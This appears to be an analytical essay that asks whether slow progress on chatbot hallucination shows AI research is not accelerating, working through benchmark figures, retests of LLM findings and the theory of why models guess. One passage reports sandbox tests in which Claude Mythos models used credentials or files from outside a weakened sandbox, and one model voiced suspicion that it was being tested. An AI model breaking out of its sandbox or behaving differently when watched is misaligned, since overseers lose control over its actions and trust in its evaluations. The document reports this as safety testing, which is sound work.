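# Slow Fixes for Known AI Flaws as Evidence about AI-Accelerated Research

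## The argument from unfixed flaws and what it assumes

The argument from unfixed flaws is that any speed-up of artificial intelligence (AI) research by AI must be small or a long way off, because AI companies haven't fixed a well-known flaw in their models. The companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, report that the models now help to build their own successors and that this speeds up AI research. Yet the models still make things up, as they did when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, although everyone in the field knows about the problem and it puts customers off. On this argument, the companies would have fixed the problem by now if AI were speeding up their research by much.

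The argument is appealing partly because anyone can check its starting point. Users can see a chatbot invent a quotation, but the evidence about research speed is held inside a few companies, so outsiders have good reason to want an indirect way to judge it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, let the outside evaluation group METR examine such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of what METR found most informative.

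### The terms

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In 2026 a technology reporter lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. *AI-accelerated research* is AI research that goes faster because AI systems do part of it. For example, Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it hands a growing share of AI development to its own models and works faster as a result.

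Two numbers can describe how much AI speeds up AI research. *Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher or engineer gets done in a given time. Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, quotes a software engineer who guessed that a week's task now took him two days, which on a five-day week would be a labour uplift of 2.5. *Progress speed-up* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before. If models gain in one year what used to take two, the progress speed-up is 2. It is usually smaller than the labour uplift, because research also needs things that coding tools don't multiply, such as computing power for experiments. An engineer can therefore be right that he works 2.5 times as fast even if his company's models improve only slightly faster than they used to.

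*Time horizon* measures a model's capability as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that on certain software tasks the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. The measure doesn't directly count false statements, so it can rise steeply while hallucination falls slowly.

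### Who argues this way

The closest published version of the argument comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies current chatbots. In *26 months of ridicule and failure*, Marcus contrasts the daily claims of "exponential progress" and the tens of billions of dollars invested with the persistence of hallucinations. In an article for Fortune (2025), he made a similar point about Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had given it fifteen times the computing power of Grok 2, but users quickly found it unreliable.

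Marcus gives his strongest version of the argument in an interview with Big Think. He lists planning, reasoning, reliability and telling facts from misinformation, among other abilities, and says that researchers have solved none of these problems, although the field has perhaps ten or a hundred times more money than before. An argument about research speed could use the same reasoning, that if an input rises enormously and a flaw remains, the input can't be having the effect its promoters claim. But Marcus's input is money, and his target is deep learning as a route to intelligence. Reaching a conclusion about AI-accelerated research requires replacing money with research labour. Progress on the listed problems has also been uneven, and reasoning has improved a great deal while hallucination has persisted. Williams recounts how, in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with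 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Marcus also makes a separate economic argument, which goes back to August 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) responds to the argument that things are improving by saying they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. A person could agree with this and still believe that AI research had doubled in speed.

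Other writers have raised related points. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, described an obvious fault on Claude's website, a text box that loaded twice, which affected every paying customer of a company whose own AI tool writes around 80% of its code. The fault was fixed within three days of the complaint spreading online, which suggests that nobody had been looking for it, rather than that it was slow to repair. Scientific American asks why a model behind ChatGPT hasn't coded itself into "ultraintelligence", and answers that people still have to set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Self-improvement or self-deception?*, connects hallucination to self-improvement more directly, but its concern is that models that write code for their successors build their own mistakes into them.

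Two sceptics who published in the autumn of 2026, Naam and Salvaggio, don't belong on this list because they argue from other evidence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve AI but argues from capability trends and diminishing returns that the process won't run away. Naam (2026) also argues from capability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with well-known forecasts. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that models have improved most where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and that this improvement may not carry over to research. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions of papers submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published, and the papers' human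 authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed to recognise when an approach had stopped working and they needed to start again. The experiment tests research ability directly, so it is better evidence than an inference from chatbots' mistakes.

### What people forecast in 2023

Some of the argument's force comes from a forecast that proved too optimistic. In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in Delhi who used language models to invent recipes, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about hallucinated ingredients. Altman thought that OpenAI would get the problem to a much better place in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. O'Brien (2023) reported the exchange in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*.

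The two years ended in June 2025, and people were still talking about hallucination. Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* that month. According to The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse*, OpenAI had also found higher rates of hallucination in two of its newer models, o3 and o4-mini, and a spokesperson said the company was working to lower them. It is harder to tell without figures whether the problem had nonetheless become much less serious. In May 2026, Axios acknowledged that AI tools might be hallucinating less but warned that their remaining errors were harder to spot.

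Other forecasts from that summer were harder to refute. Bill Gates wrote in July 2023 that he was optimistic that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", but he gave no date. The forecast that has held up best of the three came from Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, a startup that built its writing tools on the big laboratories' models. He told O'Brien that hallucination might never disappear but would probably keep getting better.

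Altman's missed estimate is weak evidence about acceleration, though, because he gave it in 2023 and his answer didn't rely on AI doing the research. It is a reason to discount what laboratories promise about this particular flaw.

### Three claims about acceleration

The claim that AI is accelerating AI research can mean that research is faster now, that it will be much faster within a few years, or that each advance will speed up the next until progress becomes explosive. People often conflate these claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

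Anthropic's safety policy describes a threshold of dramatic acceleration, at which overall capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. This is a progress speed-up of 2. METR's study of Anthropic put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads that study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

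The claim is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes what he calls a naive extrapolation from METR's figure and gets less than a year to full recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

The explosive version is the oldest, dating to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but expects progress to look more like a straight line. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that an explosion requires the self-improvement loop to close, to give bigger gains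 on each round, and not to lose efficiency to friction. He expects friction to prevent this, partly because a researcher who gains a lot from directing four AI agents can't think up useful work for four hundred.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can grow towards infinity at a definite date only if the time for each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If every round took at least a month, at most 24 would fit. Progress could still be faster than exponential without capability reaching infinity at a definite date.

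Someone can therefore accept one claim and stay cautious about another. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. The explosion depends on whether the loop could keep accelerating with computing power held fixed, and he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop it.

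Hallucination bears on these claims in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, its persistence may be a symptom of slow research at present, but only about fourteen months of that evidence is useful. The faster pace that METR found dates from October 2025, so believers and sceptics alike would expect the flaw to have survived through 2023, 2024 and most of 2025. Second, hallucination is an obstacle to future research, because nobody can safely leave a project to a model that invents its results. The size of that obstacle depends on how badly models hallucinate while doing research, and the pace at which public chatbots improve is at best a rough guide to that.

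### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from slow fixes runs as follows:

1. Laboratories are fixing hallucination slowly.
2. They are trying hard to fix it.
3. Faster research would fix it sooner.
4. So AI research is not much faster than it was.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If hallucination is fading slowly, that could be because research is slow, laboratories are putting their effort elsewhere, or something other than research speed is delaying the fix. The argument relies on the first explanation, so it works only if the other two can be ruled out.

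Chatbots still hallucinate, but this doesn't show that the fix is slow, since hallucinations could be halving every year and still occur. Calling the fix slow requires a rate of improvement and something to compare it with, so the next step is to measure how often successive models hallucinate.

Explaining why hallucinations persist requires knowing how hard laboratories are trying to fix them, and the evidence on that conflicts. Laboratories have a commercial motive, since a company that can't eliminate hallucinations limits its commercial potential, as Marcus says in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Axios notes that they have also spent years on remedies such as retrieval-augmented generation, which has the model base its answer on relevant documents. But Axios also argued in 2025 that AI makers could do more and were putting speed and scale first. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer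 scientist who co-founded an AI company, told Axios in 2026 that developers optimise for things like user satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Laboratories might also use extra research speed for more research instead of fixing the flaw. In a post that appears in the introduction to Naam's first essay, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown ranks AI that can do AI research above models that sell.

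The argument also assumes that hallucination is *research-limited*, meaning that it would shrink faster with more or faster research. Several prominent critics deny this. "This isn't fixable," the linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023, and The Week reports that Amr Awadallah, who runs the AI startup Vectara, has said hallucination will never go away. If they are right, the argument fails, because a flaw that no research can remove will survive at any research speed. The more certain critics are that hallucination is permanent, the less they can use it to measure research speed. Marcus's comparison with money raises a similar problem. A flaw that outlasted a hundredfold rise in funding would very likely outlast a doubling of research speed too, so we can't use its survival to tell whether the doubling happened.

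Studies of labour uplift, the conversion of labour uplift into progress speed-up, and measurements inside the laboratories also test the conclusion, without relying on hallucination. Using them requires saying how fast "much faster" is. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives 10 false answers in every 100 and that ordinary research halves that number every two years. After fourteen months at the ordinary pace, it would give about 6.7. With a progress speed-up of 2 that applied fully to work on hallucination, it would give about 4.5, and with a speed-up of 10, fewer than 0.2. Users would notice the tenfold speed-up, but with the twofold one the chatbot would still make things up, and most users would struggle to tell that anything had changed.

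## Measuring how fast a known flaw is being fixed

To find out how fast a flaw is shrinking, somebody has to measure it at two or more dates. The answer depends heavily on how they do it, and five rules prevent the commonest mistakes:

1. Choose the flaw before looking at its trend.
2. Define the flaw once and keep the definition.
3. Use the same questions, instructions and grading at every date.
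4. Compare the best model of each date, and say what "best" means.
5. Record whether the models could search the web.

### Choosing the flaw

People used to laugh at chatbots for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Newer models almost always get it right, so it no longer works as an example of an unfixed flaw. Someone who looks for unfixed flaws today will find only those that have lasted, and may conclude that flaws last. They would reach the same conclusion however fast research moved, as long as a few flaws remained.

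One way around this is to start from a list that somebody drew up for other reasons. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) on 20 newer models, ranging from small to large, that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings came from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, according to a Russian press account by Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more").

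For each finding, the two Stanford researchers fitted a trend line to the newer models' results by release date and used it to estimate how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026. A relative effect size of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They called a finding expired if its relative effect size was 0.2 or less. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. If relative effect size is simply the new share divided by the original share, that finding would expire once the share fell to 11%.

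Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in unusual number bases, or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. The weakened ones included some social biases and the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A. Most of the findings that persisted or grew stronger concerned preferences and judgement.

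Three findings grew stronger: models favour their own work when judging, praise what the user prefers, and pick some numbers too often when asked for a random one. The Russian headline about growing flattery refers to the second finding, but it overstates the trend, because six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception had expired and models no longer tend to drop a correct answer when a user challenges it.

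Gubailovsky gives 16 months as the average life of a flaw. The shortest-lived, a habit of reasoning at length about simple arithmetic, lasted about six weeks, while a stereotyped way of describing Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. But Queen and Zou estimated lifetimes only for findings that had expired, so the average leaves out the 28 that hadn't. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the flaws were still noticeable two years after publication, so the typical flaw on the list lasts longer than two years.

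We can also use that 60% to estimate how misleading it is to choose examples only from the flaws that remain. Suppose every flaw has the same chance of disappearing in any given month. Of 50 flaws, 30 would then be left after two years. If fixes came twice as fast, 36% (0.6 × 0.6) would be left, or 18 flaws. At five times the speed, about 4 would be left. So even with a fivefold speed-up, a critic who looked for old, well-known, unfixed flaws would find some.

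The Stanford figures may overstate how quickly flaws disappear. Researchers tend to publish and cite large effects, and an effect that was large partly by luck will look smaller on a retest even if nobody has fixed anything. The original test questions are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training (contamination). The figures can also err in the other direction, because a trend that combines small and large models can lag behind the best ones.

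Hallucination is a fair flaw to choose, because Altman was already answering questions about it in June 2023, long before anyone could know how it would fare. But the standard example of it has changed since then. The familiar complaint in 2023 was invented references, which Queen and Zou count as expired. When they gave Walters and Wilder's prompt to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a citation, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the results as showing that the best models' rate of invented citations is at or near zero. The tendencies to invent names of software packages and to give false answers on niche subjects have only weakened. Hallucination would therefore count as nearly fixed if it had been defined in 2023 as fake references, but not if it had been defined as false answers about obscure subjects.

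### Defining the hallucination rate

The most useful running measurement comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A model can answer a question or abstain, for example by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis then reports three numbers:

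- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- *Hallucination rate* is wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Besides wrong answers, these include abstentions and partial answers.
- The *index* adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100.

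The three measures can rank models differently. For example, on 100 questions, Model A gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and abstains on 6. It didn't get 43 right, so its hallucination rate is 37/43, or 86%, and its index is 57 − 37 = 20. Model B gets 45 right and 11 wrong, and abstains on 44. Its hallucination rate is 11/55, or 20%, and its index is 34.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
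|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Model B | 45 | 11 | 44 | 20% | 34 |
| Model C | 75 | 11 | 14 | 44% | 64 |

A company that replaced Model A with Model B could announce that it had cut hallucination by three-quarters, and if it made the opposite switch, it could announce a 12-point gain in knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resembles Model A. In April 2026, it had the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 57%, and an index of 20, which together imply 37 wrong answers per 100 questions.

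Model C is Model B after it has learned the answers to 30 of the questions on which it used to abstain. It makes the same number of mistakes, but its hallucination rate has more than doubled, from 20% to 44%, because the denominator contains fewer questions. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will meet a false statement. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is a better guide to that.

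Journalists sometimes confuse a model's hallucination rate with the share of all questions it gets wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the test's questions. But 22% was its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it didn't answer correctly. If it had answered half the questions correctly, it would have been wrong on only 11% of the test.

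Other tests use other definitions. OpenAI has reported wrong answers as a share of all questions, which for Model A would be 37% instead of 86%. The startup Vectara has models summarise a document and checks whether they add anything that isn't in it. Voss gives the July 2026 rates on Vectara's test as 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model. A trend that combines figures from different tests may reflect a change of definition.

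### Keeping the test the same

In 2023 three computer scientists, including Zou of the Stanford retest, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The model appeared to have lost the ability within three months.

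Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) examined the claim and found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, and users needed slightly different wording to get the same ability out of it. The choice of test questions also matters. If every number on a test is prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, although neither can distinguish primes from other numbers. A change in the model's default answer can therefore look like a large loss or gain in ability.

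Some differences between versions are noise. The same 2023 comparison measured how often a single version's answers changed when it was asked again, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. It also describes a 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update a model without renaming it, so a record needs the test date as well as the model name.

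Companies withdraw old models quickly, which makes it hard to measure a fix by running the old and new models side by side. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) named fifteen models used in its experiments in late May and early June 2026. Ten of them were no longer available by mid-August. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that, among models with a known retirement date, an average of 546 days separated a biomedical paper's publication from the retirement of a model it cited. Much of the evidence about old models therefore consists of scores that nobody can recheck.

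Publication dates can also mislead. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an Oxford study of bad health advice from chatbots. The study tested only three models, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Turner found an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" and used GPT-4o for all the AI's answers. Such papers may be sound, but their results belong on a trend line at the model's release date.

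The same model can give very different results depending on how long its user lets it work. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 on its general intelligence index at 35 with the lowest effort setting and 58 with the highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A comparison of the best models at each date therefore has to specify the effort setting for each model.

Web search makes a bigger difference to what is being tested. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as a test without tools, so models have to answer from memory. Many people use chatbots that can look things up, and their experience may be better than the scores suggest. Search is only a partial remedy, because a model has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", where a model without the background knowledge might search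 for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of the Model Context Protocol. If the early scores in a trend came from memory and the later ones from models with search, part of the improvement would come from the search engine.

### Hallucination from o3 to late 2026

In 2025, OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessors, with rates of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, and 51% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These rates are false answers as a share of all questions. AA-Omniscience calculates its hallucination rate differently and uses different questions, so the OpenAI and AA-Omniscience figures can't be combined into one trend.

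The AA-Omniscience series starts in November 2025. The best results at three dates since then are:

| Date | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 28% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| April 2026 | 17% (Grok 4.20) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| October–November 2026 | 4.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 48 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The 4.2% rate is for a Google model that was still unreleased when Voss reported it, and it is the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Without that cutoff, a model that abstained on every question would have the lowest hallucination rate, zero. Artificial Analysis gives the starting rate as 26% in one place and 28% in another. With either figure, the lowest rate halved about every four and a half months over the year.

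The decline may also have sped up. From November to April, the lowest rate fell fast enough to halve in seven or eight months, and from April to November, fast enough to halve in a little over three. But this comparison is based on only three data points, each from a different company.

Artificial Analysis also changed the questions in October. It removed those that had become too easy or were public, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and cut the total to 3,000. It found that models' index scores were on average 2 points lower on the revised test, so the new questions don't seem to have raised the later models' scores. Chance probably doesn't explain the fall either, because with up to 1,650 questions not answered correctly, sampling error would move a rate of 4.2% by only about one percentage point either way.

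If anything, the fall from 28% to 4.2% understates the change, because Claude 4.5 Haiku combined its low rate with comparatively few correct answers. No model had an index above 4.8 in November 2025, which means that a model with a 28% hallucination rate could have answered at most about 26% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the highest index, is a fairer starting point. Its index of 4.8 and hallucination rate of 48% imply that it got about 36 questions in 100 right and 31 wrong, and abstained on 33. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon got at least 45 in 100 right and at most 2.3 wrong. Wrong answers therefore fell by more than 90%, although this compares a released model with an unreleased one.

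OpenAI's customers saw less improvement, at least until the spring. In November 2025 GPT-5's hallucination rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, so roughly 80% or higher. GPT-5.5's April results imply a rate of 86%. OpenAI's models had become the most knowledgeable on the test, but they still usually made up an answer when they didn't know one. A sceptic who mainly used ChatGPT that winter was describing that product accurately. The record of the best model at each date shows what AI companies have managed to do, which can be better than what a single company's customers get.

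Progress within one family of models can also go backwards. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tracked a different flaw, in which a model reaches the right answer to a science problem by a shortcut instead of sound reasoning. It compared 2,577 solutions from successive versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude Opus, with the problems held constant and a single outside judge for each family. GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts with each new version, but still took them in 13% to 37% of solutions. Claude Opus also took fewer with each version until 4.8, which took more than 4.7 and got fewer answers right. Someone who compared only the last two versions of Claude Opus would have concluded that the flaw was growing.

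### Fewer errors per answer, more errors in print

Evidence from outside the tests seems to show the opposite. Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist. The conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932. American courts have a similar problem. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier.

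These counts are compatible with the falling rates because the number of false statements also depends on how many questions people ask. If the rate per answer halves while people ask four times as many questions, the number of false statements doubles. The counts also lag, since a paper published in 2025 may contain references that a 2024 model produced. The court tracker is a running total, so it can only go up, but about 1,400 new cases in a year is still a large increase on what came before.

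The count is the right measure for a judge or a journal editor, but it is close to useless for measuring the speed of AI research because it rises as chatbots become more popular. The count may also explain why the flaw feels so persistent, since a person who reads about another lawyer's fake citations every week will find it hard to believe that the best models have almost stopped inventing them.

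### Something to compare the rate with

Other flaws have shrunk faster than hallucination. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, by weakening the sandbox and counting the scenarios in which a model uses passwords, other credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios. For its November successor, Mythos 5.2, the figure was 3.1%, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The share halved about every six weeks on average, but nearly all of the improvement had happened by the time Claude Opus 5.5 came out between the two, with a figure of 3.3%.

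Part of this improvement may be specific to the test. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The example also breaks the first rule, because it was chosen for how fast the flaw declined. It shows that a company can nearly eliminate a measured flaw within months, but it isn't evidence of how quickly flaws are usually fixed, and neither is a flaw chosen for its persistence. The 50 findings in the Stanford study are a much better guide to the usual speed.

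A useful test of whether research has sped up would compare the same flaw's rate of decline before and after AI began to contribute much to the research. Comparing different flaws doesn't test this. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, and the first AA-Omniscience results came out in mid-November 2025, so the whole series falls within the period of supposed acceleration and has no earlier baseline. OpenAI's results for o3 suggest that hallucination was not falling steadily before then, but they come from one company and from different tests.

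The Stanford data are more promising for this purpose because the 20 models include releases from before and after October 2025. If AI had doubled the speed of research on these flaws, their effects should shrink about twice as fast between releases after that date as before it. A single trend line through all the models would average the two periods and hide the difference. The delay before a change reaches a released model would make the difference even harder to see.

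The argument's first premise, that laboratories are fixing hallucination slowly, is hard to defend for the best models of late 2026. Their hallucination rate fell by more than four-fifths on the only test with a year of results for them. But without earlier results from the same test, this drop doesn't show that AI sped up the research.

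## Finding out why a flaw persists

The argument from unfixed flaws works only if hallucination persists because researchers haven't worked out how to fix it. If a company already knows how to fix a flaw but has reasons to leave it alone, the flaw wouldn't shrink even if its researchers worked ten times as fast. The argument therefore needs evidence of why hallucination persists, as well as a measurement of it.

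### Four causes and a test

Known flaws usually survive for one or more of four reasons. The science may be hard, so that nobody has a method that works. The fix may cost users something they want, such as speed or a direct answer. Incentives may reward the flaw, for example if a model that has it ranks higher on leaderboards. Or few people may be working on it. Each cause leaves different signs:

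| Cause | Sign | What faster research would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science | No method removes the flaw, even in an experiment | Fix it sooner, if anything can |
| Cost to users | A method works, but answers become slower, dearer or less useful | Help only by finding a cheaper method |
| Incentives | A method works and users gain, but the developer's scores or sales fall | Little, until the incentive changes |
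| Neglect | The flaw shrinks quickly once somebody works on it | Fix it once somebody has time to spare |

To tell the causes apart, an investigator can first look for any method that reduces the flaw, even in a small experiment. If one exists, the next step is to apply it and see what gets worse, and for whom. If nothing important gets worse, the investigator can check whether anybody was working on the flaw. The flaw's persistence is good evidence of slow research only if the cause is a scientific problem that is hard but solvable.

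### How a model comes to state falsehoods

The most detailed diagnosis of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. Nature published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The 2025 paper traces hallucination to two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the base model to make it more helpful and truthful.

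For pretraining, they compare producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible false statements. The task is to label each item valid or false. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible false statements, we count the model as labelling a statement valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

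share of false output ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model is like a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time.

The proof treats the two ways to fail the quiz separately. A model can rate a false statement too high, which means producing it with a probability above 1/E. That statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the false output as to the quiz errors. A model can also rate a true statement too low. If the model is calibrated, its low-rated statements have the same total probability in its output as in the training text. The true ones can take up at most V/E of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

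For example, suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and always names a date when asked. The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date false. It gets the false half of the quiz right and the valid half wrong, for an error rate of 50%. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%. By the formula, at least 99.5% of the model's answers will be false if it is perfectly calibrated. This is consistent with picking a date at random, which would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

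A base model could avoid all falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict text very badly. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero. If the model's high ratings were too high or too low as a group, scaling them all up or down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. Falsehoods therefore arise even if the training text contains no errors.

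### Facts that appear only once

The formula predicts few errors when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and many when there is none, as with birthdays. For facts without a pattern, the number of errors depends on how many of those facts appear exactly once in the training text.

The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen only once. If a training set mentions birthdays a billion times, and 20% of those mentions are the only one for that person, then about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whom the training set leaves out. A calibrated base model can only guess at those answers. After small corrections for sample size and lucky guesses, the theorem gives a minimum of about 19% false answers. Kalai and colleagues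 also prove that a calibrated model's rate of false answers can be within a fraction of a percentage point of 20%, so the minimum is nearly exact.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or abstention. In that version, a statement is a fact only if the source documents contain it. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer proof allows any division of statements into valid and false, so it fits the ordinary meaning of hallucination better.

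Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to the task. Chatbots invented references, for example, although the theorem gives no reason to expect many such errors. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most publications appear in the training text many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is another example, because models read text in chunks, and "DEEPSEEK" might reach them as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in that word. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

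This distinction fits the Stanford retest, in which invented references and miscounted letters had disappeared but false answers on niche subjects had only decreased. Similarly, *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented on questions about well-established science. Most of the errors that better models could remove are gone. But a better model still can't recall a fact that was missing from its training text, so it must look the fact up or decline to answer.

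### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers choose among models by their test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

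*Why Language Models Hallucinate* checked ten influential tests of mathematics, coding, science and general ability. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while an otherwise fair answer with made-up facts could get a 5 or 6. In a talk of the same name, Vempala says this kind of grading also damages calibration. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

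OpenAI's summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Guessing gave o4-mini its lead in accuracy. For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, in which o4-mini's accuracy was 20.6% and GPT-5-mini's was 16.0%. They then told both models that there was no penalty for mistakes and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 20%.

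### The scoring rule

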